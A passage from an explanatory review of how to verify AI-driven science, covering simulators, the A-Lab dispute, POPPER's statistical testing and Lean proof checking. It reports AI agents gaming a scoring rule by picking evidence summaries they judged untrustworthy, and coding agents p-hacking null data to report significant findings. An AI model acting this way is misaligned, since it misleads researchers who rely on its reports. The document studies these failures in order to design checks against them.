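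The four hidden effects are classic pitfalls of this kind of measurement, so a model may recognise them from textbooks. Nobody yet knows how well Astra or Fable would do with an effect that has not been described before. Weston and colleagues tested only heat conduction and did not collect human results for comparison.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

People who claim that a method works usually also explain why, and the explanation determines where else others will expect it to work. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this with Geant4, which physicists use to simulate particles passing through matter. The simulated detector sits in ice and records flashes of light from passing muons and electrons. An AI agent had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons can be used to distinguish muons from electrons.

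Photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and one short piece of its track sends light directly at the detector, producing a sharp early burst followed by a few later photons. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first is therefore a good way to tell the two apart. In one set of simulated events at a distance of 10 metres, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

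Eulig ran 28 complete attempts at the task, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven (four with Claude, three with Gemini), the agent's result held up when Eulig recomputed it from the agent's data, but the agent defended it with physics that the same data contradict. Eulig calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". In an eighth attempt, the result itself did not hold up when recomputed, so Eulig counted it as an ordinary error.

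Three of the seven agents made the mistake of measuring the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span, when a fixed window of one nanosecond would have worked. At 10 metres this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst, which is backwards. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons (a median of 114 against 14). More photons make a very late one more likely, and a single late photon stretches the time span so much that the first quarter includes nearly all the others. The measure therefore mostly reflected the number of photons. At 25 metres, where the counts were about equal, the share was 51% for both particles.

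Another agent had received a false hint that electrons have the larger early share. It checked the hint against its data and rejected it. It then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and argued that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. It didn't check this claim as carefully as it had checked the hint, and its own table gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

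Eulig proposes a regime-shift check for explanations like this one:

1. Take the explanation that the agent gives for its result.
2. Derive a prediction from it, such as "electrons have the larger spread", for a condition that the agent did not use to support the claim.
3. Find data for that condition, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction is wrong, send the claim to a person before anyone relies on it.

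For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the claim that electron showers always give a larger spread than muons. In its own data, muons have the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres, so the check flags the claim.

The regime-shift check flags four of the seven cases, all claims that went beyond the conditions supporting them. Eulig caught the three agents with the stretched time window by recomputing their results with the fixed window. This method requires knowing the right measure in advance, so it is useful for replicating known results but not for making new discoveries. Passing the regime-shift check is also fairly weak evidence, since a wrong explanation can predict one extra condition correctly.

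The study shows that this failure happens, but not how often. The 28 episodes were not a random sample, and even if they had been, seven failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 43%. In five of the Claude episodes, the prompt supplied the right measure. None of five Claude episodes with a five-step procedure failed this way, but both Gemini episodes with it did. Eulig labelled the episodes alone and designed both checks afterwards, so their catching all seven failures does not establish a detection rate. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

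### The best of 10,000 candidates

Missing physics does more damage when a program uses the simulator to choose among many candidates. Suppose $N$ candidates are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that an error exceeds $z\sigma$ falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so about $Ne^{-z^2/2}$ of the candidates have errors that large. That number drops to one at $z=\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The score of the best candidate is therefore too high by roughly

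$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For 10,000 candidates the formula gives 4.3 standard deviations, and an exact calculation gives 3.9.

In the chip example, suppose a language model proposes 10,000 cooling plates, each with a true ratio of temperature rise to limit of 1.05, so all of them should fail. If the simulator's error in this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.02, each plate has a 0.6% chance of appearing to pass. About 62 plates will appear to pass, and the best will have a simulated ratio of about 0.97. Running the same simulator again would not help, because it would make the same error on the same plate. A measurement, or a second simulator with independent errors, would give ratios of around 1.05 for most of these plates.

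Candidates usually differ in real quality too. If the standard deviation of their true values is $\tau$, the expected overrating of the winner falls to about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With $\tau=\sigma$ and 10,000 candidates, the winner's score is inflated by about three standard deviations of error, and the winner is better than average by about the same amount. Picking the best score therefore still finds better candidates. Correcting the inflated score requires knowing the number of candidates, $N$.

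### Choosing the evidence after seeing the verdict

A search over very few options can do as much harm if some of them are systematically wrong. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026), presented at a NeurIPS workshop on simulation, describes a case with only twelve options.

Their agent looks for the equation behind some simulated data, such as measurements of a substance that drifts and spreads in a current. A checking program has a list of eight terms that the equation might contain, such as a diffusion term for spreading, and tries all 92 combinations of one to three terms. It can accept a combination, report that the true equation needs a term outside its list, or give no verdict. The program works from a numerical summary of the data, made up of integrals of the data multiplied by smooth test functions. The agent can choose only how many time samples (7,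 13 or 25) and how many test functions (two to five) the summary uses. It cannot change the data, the program or the program's thresholds.

With 25 samples and two functions, the program finds the right equation for the drifting substance, and the mismatch between equation and data is 0.006. With seven samples and five functions, the samples are too sparse to integrate the faster-oscillating functions accurately. This numerical error raises the mismatch to 0.953, and the program wrongly reports that physics is missing.

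The agent's score favored the bad summary. It gave 10 points for any definite verdict, at most 1 more for a convincing acceptance, and up to 4 more for a rejection with a large mismatch. The wrong verdict scored 13.77 and the right one 10.87. Always choosing the highest-scoring summary led to wrong rejections in all 1,500 cases where the true equation was on the list. Oikonomou and Raonic later retuned the score's constants on other data, which at best reduced the errors to 13 in 180.

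On PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physical systems, the same approach produced false positives. In 69 of 900 cases, the program accepted an equation without diffusion although the system included it. These wrong equations typically had a mismatch of 0.0033, while the right ones had 0.0086 on the most detailed summary. Choosing the equation with the smaller mismatch would therefore have favored the wrong one.

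Oikonomou and Raonic also let three Claude models choose the summary under different instructions. The models chose summaries with wrong verdicts in 2 to 7 of 180 cases when asked to be accurate, in 102 to 174 when asked to maximise the score, and in 179 or 180 when asked to report missing physics. They seemed able to recognise the problem, since Opus 4.8, in separate prompts, named the summary with seven samples and five functions as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. It still chose that summary in 175 of those 188 cases when asked to report missing physics.

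One safeguard is to accept a verdict only if four summaries agree on it, each with the same number of time samples but a different number of test functions. This rule gave three wrong verdicts in 1,800 cases and left 362 undecided. Always using 25 samples and five functions gave 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 undecided. The fixed choice did better on PDEBench, where it was right in all 900 cases, while the agreement rule was never wrong but left 255 undecided. Fixing the summary before anyone sees a verdict is simpler, and on this evidence it is a reasonable default. Neither rule has been tested with an agent that can build its own summaries.

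### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known case of missing physics in automated discovery involves the A-Lab, a real robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes and identifies solid compounds without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described it in November 2023 in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

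The team chose its target compounds by their simulated stability. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team took computed energies from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. It kept compounds that were stable or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of stability.

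This test depends on the energies of the competing compounds as well as the target's own. If a calculation makes a competitor look too unstable, the target looks more stable than it is. Szymanski and colleagues failed to make some targets that were probably on their list because of such errors. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that is highly unstable according to the calculations. For YbMoO₄, a poor modelling choice in the database had made a well-known ytterbium oxide look too unstable.

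Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models identified the compounds in each pattern. A program then confirmed the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab kept trying new recipes for a target compound until the target made up more than half of the product or the recipes ran out.

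The simulation left out the disorder found in many crystals, where two metals share the same set of positions at random. Standard calculations cannot represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so the Materials Project contains only ordered versions, in which the metals form a regular pattern. The database can therefore contain an unreported ordered version of a disordered compound that chemists have known for decades, and a search for unreported compounds will pick it out.

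In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that this had happened on a large scale and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes.

| Problem | Products, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
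| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

In the crystal predicted for Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel sit in a regular arrangement, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured X-ray pattern lacks that peak and looks like that of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits such a mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide, so for a three-to-one mixture it should be about 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's structure file.

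X-rays cannot always show whether a compound's structure is ordered or disordered. The A-Lab reported five compounds of lead, antimony and a further metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the ordered and disordered structures have almost identical calculated patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. A good fit to the ordered structure is therefore no evidence of order. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

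Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab team, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023 by providing more data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. But both an ordered and a disordered crystal can contain the right ingredients. Chemistry World quotes Ceder accepting that a person could do a better refinement and saying that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

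Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and now count 36 successes among 57 targets. They class four more as inconclusive, because X-rays alone cannot show that the target is present, and they removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They count a product as a success whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered.

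That definition removes much of the disagreement. The A-Lab may well have made most of its targets in the looser sense, and Leeman and colleagues may still be right that most of the products were known disordered materials. The two sides still differ on the quality of the fits. The re-analysis found that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without including the target. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed their data from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive, so the re-analysis probably deserves more weight on whether a compound of the right general structure was present. But it doesn't establish that the atoms were ordered. Showing that would require the missing peak at 21 degrees for Mg₃NiO₄, and a technique other than X-ray powder diffraction for the tin compound.

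## Statistical tests that agents run on existing data

The A-Lab had to make each compound before anyone could check it. In biology and the social sciences, the relevant measurements often already exist, and a language model can write the code to analyse them in minutes. The main risks are that the model runs a test that has little to do with the hypothesis, or runs many tests and reports the best one.

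A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect. For the ZAP70 claim, the null hypothesis is that the gene does not regulate interleukin-2. The test returns a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. Someone who rejects null hypotheses whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will wrongly reject at most 5% of the true ones. This limit holds for a single test chosen in advance, so an agent that decides after each result whether to run another test needs a different way to combine the evidence.

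### How POPPER adds up evidence

POPPER, the system that Huang and colleagues demonstrated on ZAP70, works in rounds:

1. A design agent derives a testable implication, such as "If ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, the activity of the two genes should not be correlated across tissues." It sees the names of the available tables and columns and the results of earlier rounds, but not the data.
2. Another language model scores the test's relevance to the hypothesis and rejects weak proposals.
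3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, which returns a p-value.
4. A formula converts the p-value into an e-value, and POPPER multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate the user will accept, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, unless it has used up its budget of three to five tests.

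An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *POPPER* (Jin, 2025), a set of slides by one of the system's creators, mentions that an e-value can be understood as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1, bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds, and puts all the winnings into the next bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1, whatever the bets and whenever the gambler stops. The chance of finishing with $10 or more is therefore at most 10%, since a higher chance would push the expected wealth above $1.

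The conversion formula is

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is exact, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of $e$ is 1. The numbers in POPPER's logs correspond to $\kappa=0.5$, which gives $e=0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value above 0.25 shrinks the product. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 by itself, whereas an ordinary test with $\alpha=0.1$ needs only 0.1, but the stricter requirement allows testing to continue or stop after any round.

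For ZAP70, the calculation goes as follows.

| Round | Question | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is ZAP70's activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
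| 4 | Are rare ZAP70 variants associated with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

Huang and colleagues report a final value of 30.78, which matches apart from rounding. They don't say how they counted the failed test. Their published algorithm leaves failed tests out, which would have given about 61, so the reported total implies that the third round counted as $p=1$. In another of their logs, the agent returns $p=1$ for a test it could not run. Both totals are well above 10, so ZAP70 passes either way.

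POPPER's limit on false positives rests on three assumptions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. Second, each e-value must be valid given the data from earlier rounds, so the agents must choose each test without knowing the data it will use, whether from earlier rounds or from their training. Third, the decision to stop may depend only on the results so far. A program can easily guarantee the third, but the first two depend largely on the language models.

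### Error rates, power and the comparison with experts

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns in the databases so that the tested relationships no longer existed. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set $\alpha$ to 10%. One of the three benchmarks consists of 86 published findings from six fields. The other two concern genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, respectively, and use a large gene-editing experiment in T cells as approximate ground truth.

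| | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positive rate without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positive rate with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Power (true hypotheses that pass) | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and does not account for stopping as soon as the result looks good. The choice of language model matters at least as much as the statistics. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

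Nine computational biologists each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses with the same data. The rates on Jin's slides imply that POPPER and the biologists each confirmed six of the nine true hypotheses, and that one had one false positive and the other had two. POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The study had only nine hypotheses of each kind, so it could easily have missed a large difference in accuracy. Two of the biologists also described themselves as beginners at analysing genetic data.

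Huang and colleagues also had a language model sort 128 of POPPER's failed runs by cause, and agreed with 93% of the labels they checked by hand. In 36% of failures the agent had misinterpreted a p-value, in 28% it had chosen ineffective tests, and in 17% a test did not follow from the hypothesis. They found one case of made-up information and no sign of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant).

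### Where POPPER's assumptions fail

One of POPPER's false positives concerns the gene RAB39A. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether those variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It got a p-value of $2.8\times10^{-13}$, which raised the product to about a million. But variants near a gene often change that gene's activity, whether or not the gene is related to interleukin-2.

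Even sensible-looking tests can break the first assumption. Tissues differ in how many T cells they contain, so two genes that are active mainly in T cells will be correlated across tissues even if neither regulates the other. The second ZAP70 test has this problem. For another gene, LCP2, the product was 0.41 after three rounds. POPPER then tested whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, and the result ($p=0.00008$) raised the product to 22.7. In the RAB39A run, the design agent had rejected the same kind of test because a gene can be active in immune tissue for other reasons. Shuffling the data removes many such real but irrelevant patterns, so the false positive rates measured on shuffled data are probably too low.

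Huang and colleagues assume, but do not test, that the models' training was independent of the data. Their databases are public, and the models were probably trained on papers about them. General knowledge from training does not make a test invalid. An agent that proposes ZAP70 because of earlier experiments on mice can still get a valid p-value from new data. But the p-value can be misleading if the model has learned chance patterns in the dataset it is about to use. If its training included a report that two genes happen to be correlated in GTEx, the tissue database used here, it can "predict" that correlation and be sure of getting a low p-value. The shuffled data could not reveal this problem, because they were new to the model.

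POPPER also reuses data, although Jin lists fresh data in each round as a condition for valid e-values. When it tested the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same GTEx table, and three of them measured the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. The p-values were 0.031, 0.18, 0.028 and 0.056, and the e-values calculated from them had a product of 20.9. GRAP2 does regulate interleukin-2, so POPPER's conclusion was correct. But if the first correlation had been a coincidence, the later tests would have counted it again.

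How much this matters depends on the number of rounds. In the extreme case where every round repeats the same test, the product after $r$ rounds is $(0.5/\sqrt{p})^r$, which reaches 10 if

$$p\le\frac{0.25}{10^{2/r}}$$

With five rounds, the maximum in the gene experiments, the limit is 0.0995, so the false positive rate would still be just under 10%. With ten rounds it would be 16%, and with no maximum it would approach 25%. A low measured error rate over a few rounds therefore doesn't show that the assumption holds.

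### Agents that choose what to report

Most coding agents have no such safeguards. They look at the data, try several analyses and report one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result (p ≤ 0.05) in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because their choice of analyses also depended on the data.

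Agents do not always skew their results this much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two agents on a social science question and told them to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both increases were within the margin of error. The first agent skewed its verdicts more than its estimates. Part of the difference is probably that the hypothesis was fixed in this study, whereas the agents in the zero-effect simulations could also choose which effect to report.

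Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses an advantage agents have over human researchers, which is that anyone can reset them and run them again. It multiplies the reported p-value by

$$\lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis}\mid\text{its p-value is this low or lower})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis})}$$

To estimate $\lambda$, they draw random subsets of the data and run the agent's original code on each. A subset is favourable if the code gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one. They then rerun the agent on some favourable subsets and some others. Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent picks the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsets and 25% of the others. If there is no effect, 3% of datasets are favourable, so the overall chance of picking the analysis is $0.03\times0.60+0.97\times0.25$, or 26%. That makes $\lambda$ about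 $0.60/0.26$, or 2.3, and the corrected p-value $0.03\times2.3$, or 0.069, which is no longer significant.

In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. On data from a study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked good, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but its $\lambda$ was still 2.42.

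The method relies on agents describing their own analyses accurately. They must also choose the same analysis fairly often, which is unlikely if they are told only to find something interesting. The method does not protect against a researcher who rewrites the instruction after seeing the results. The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration fails if the analysis uses a language model that is already available, because the researcher can test the plan before registering it. As the title suggests, the remedy is to register a plan for a model that does not exist yet.

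### Testing many hypotheses at once

A filter with a low false positive rate can still have a high false discovery rate. If someone submits 200 false hypotheses to a test with a 5% false positive rate, up to 10 will pass on average, and all of those validations will be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating POPPER's validated hypotheses as true discoveries. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight, which at a 5% rate could produce up to 100 false positives.

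The strictest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of hypotheses $m$. For 200 hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of 5%, each would need an e-value of at least 4,000. The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, known as eBH, is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false positive. It ranks the hypotheses by e-value, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest satisfies

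$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{m}{\alpha k}$$

and validates the top $k$. If only one hypothesis passes, it still needs 4,000, but if ten pass, each needs only 400.

Each false hypothesis among the $k$ validated ones adds $1/k$ to the false share. Its e-value $e$ is at least $m/(\alpha k)$, so $1/k$ is at most $\alpha e/m$. There are at most $m$ false hypotheses, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. This proof doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent, which is useful when an agent tests hundreds of related genes on the same tables.

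Huang and colleagues mention eBH but did not try it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which looks for unwanted behaviour in AI models, draws on eBH research and notes that POPPER tests only one hypothesis at a time. POPPER would have to change to work with eBH, because it stops testing once the product reaches 10. In a batch of 200 hypotheses with $\alpha=0.1$, ZAP70's value of 30.8 would pass only if about 65 hypotheses had values at least that high. POPPER would therefore have to test promising hypotheses for longer, ideally on fresh data.

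Correcting for multiple testing doesn't help if the e-value itself is wrong. RAB39A's e-value of about a million would pass eBH even as the only discovery among 100,000 hypotheses. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* describes a similar problem in machine learning, where generated code can accidentally train a model on its test data and the resulting p-values can be too low for any correction to fix.

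### Can analysis replace an experiment?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents analysing existing data lack the feedback that makes coding agents work. A coding agent can run each version of a program and rule out those that fail. When an agent analyses a fixed dataset, another round of analysis usually adds another plausible explanation. Ruling out most of these explanations requires new experiments designed so that competing explanations predict different results. Fa and Culjak also rely on the standard point that observational data support a causal claim only with assumptions about how the data arose, and that the same data cannot test those assumptions.

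In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey with opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded. The first agent found that symptom scores fell by 0.0045 points per unit of vitamin D, with a 95% range of 0.0023 to 0.0068. The second found a rise of 0.0005 points, with a range from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second range includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent mostly produced a less precise answer, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of no effect.

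Fa and Culjak conclude that agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Until then, every claim should come with serious attempts to refute it, which agents can now make with little effort. They welcome POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but cite RAB39A to show that searching existing data for refutations can still go wrong.

Statistical tests on existing data can still make experiments far more efficient. POPPER passes 58% of true interleukin-2 hypotheses and about 8% of false ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about seven. If 2% of the submitted hypotheses are true, about 13% of those that pass will be, and a laboratory would need to test about eight candidates, instead of 50, for each true one. Existing data also contain natural experiments. People inherit gene variants largely by chance,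 so a link between ZAP70 variants and immune traits is better evidence of causation than a correlation across tissues. For some questions, such as how immigration affects support for welfare, a decisive experiment may never be possible.

This reply makes a good case for using analysis to choose experiments, and it shows that Fa and Culjak underrate what a well-chosen test can rule out. It gives much weaker support for treating POPPER's verdicts as established causes. The factor of seven comes from shuffled data and could be lower for real genes that are active in T cells but don't regulate interleukin-2. A larger dataset would only make a misleading correlation more statistically significant. Switching off ZAP70 in T cells would rule out differences in the number of T cells between tissues as the explanation.

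### Data that a model generated or filled in

All of these tests assume that the data are measurements. Researchers are now considering using generative models to fill in missing values, create comparison groups or replace private patient records. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports on an opinion article in which the computational biologist Thomas Burger examines ten such uses. Burger argues that the risk depends on whether the output is an idea that an experiment will test or data that serve as evidence. A model that wrongly recommends a drug for testing wastes time and money, whereas one that adds a false pattern to the data can make an ineffective drug look effective or hide the effect of one that works.

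Generated data can mislead a test even if the model copies the real data faithfully. Suppose a study of 50 patients finds an effect as large as its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.32, far from statistically significant. A model trained on those patients then generates 450 more with the same pattern. If all 500 are analyzed as real patients, the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 and the p-value falls to 0.0016. Without any new measurements, POPPER would then produce an e-value of 12.6, enough to validate the hypothesis in one round.

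Filling in missing values can have a similar effect. If a model estimates missing interleukin-2 values from ZAP70 activity, the estimates will follow whatever relationship the model has learned from data or text, and a test for that relationship will partly test the model's assumptions. The standard statistical remedy is to fill the gaps several times with random variation and include the differences between versions in the uncertainty. This works only if the model is roughly right.

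POPPER's instructions forbid the coding agent to invent placeholder genes or p-values, but they don't stop it from using generated values that are already in a database. Öz quotes Burger's warning that investigators will struggle to notice such changes unless they deeply understand how the model worked. If a database labeled every generated value, an agent could at least repeat the test on the measured values alone.

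## Formal proof checking and whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even a well-designed statistical test lets some false hypotheses through. In pure mathematics, a machine-checked proof can bring the false positive rate close to zero, so the benchmark of Erdős problems accepted only such proofs. But the proof guarantees only the statement written in the proof assistant's language, which may not match the English statement people usually care about.

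### Definitions, statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes it as a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, with a small trusted kernel that checks them. Here is a complete example, which proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

def EvenNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k

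theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : EvenNumber m) (hn : EvenNumber n) :
    EvenNumber (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers maintain. The line starting with `def` defines $n$ as even if $n=2k$ for some natural number $k$. The statement of the theorem runs from its name to the sign `:=`. Its hypotheses are that $m$ and $n$ are even, and its conclusion is that $m+n$ is even. The proof, which comes after `by`, takes the numbers $a$ and $b$ with $m=2a$ and $n=2b$ and uses $a+b$ as the $k$ for the sum. The arithmetic is done by `omega`, a program that handles simple equations between whole numbers.

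Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of the type "natural number". Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` only build the expression. The kernel then goes through the finished expression, applies a short list of logical rules, and accepts the proof only if the expression has the type that the statement demands. A bug in `omega` can therefore stop Lean from finding a proof, but the kernel would still reject a wrong one. (The kernel can have bugs too, but that is a separate problem.)

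Lean code compiles if Lean can process it without an error, but a file can compile without containing a complete proof. A user can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, therefore counts a proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

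Acceptance then establishes that the formal statement follows from those axioms, with every term meaning exactly what the code defines it to mean. This holds however long the proof is. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines of Lean. Relying on the result doesn't require reading them all, but someone does need to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

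### Well-formed statements with the wrong meaning

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. With different variable names, its content is

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This seems to express that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in natural numbers if $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because compiling a statement doesn't require it to be true. The kernel will never accept a proof of it, so this mistake cannot produce a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it could produce a bogus refutation, since the kernel would accept a one-line proof that the statement is false.

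A statement that is true for the wrong reason is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, all of which compile. In English, the theorem might read "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.

| Version | Content | Status |
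|---|---|---|
| A | If $K$ is compact and not empty, some $x$ in $K$ satisfies $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | Faithful |
| B | The same, without the condition that $K$ is not empty | False, because an empty set contains no $x$ |
| C | If $K$ is compact and not empty, then for every $y$ in $K$ some $x$ in $K$ satisfies $f(y)\le f(x)$ | True but trivial, since $x$ can be $y$ itself |

Version C only swaps the order of "for every $y$" and "some $x$". A system asked to prove the extreme value theorem could prove Version C in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Version B is the more literal translation, because the English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which mathematicians add without thinking about it.

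If the formal statement is stronger than the intended one, a correct claim may fail (a false negative), and if it is weaker, an incorrect claim can pass. A weaker statement does no harm if its proof also establishes the intended one. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis when Boris Alexeev proved it with an AI system, but the proof never used it.

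### Where misformalisations come from

A misformalisation is a formal statement that compiles but doesn't express what its author intended. Contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* collection have fixed 291 of them. The *Formal Conjectures* paper sorts these by whether the error arose in the translation, in something the source left unsaid, or in the source itself.

| Level | Type | Cases | Example |
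|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3.1%) | A misplaced bracket put "equals infinity" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35.4%) | A definition required all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, but in Lean a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, nearly all of them 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48.1%) | The formal version left out a condition that the source includes |
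| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (7.9%) | The source meant "for all large enough $N$", but the formal version covered every $N$ from 1 upwards |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5.2%) | A 1969 restatement of a problem lost the words "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The original wording of Erdős Problem 728 did not express the intended question |

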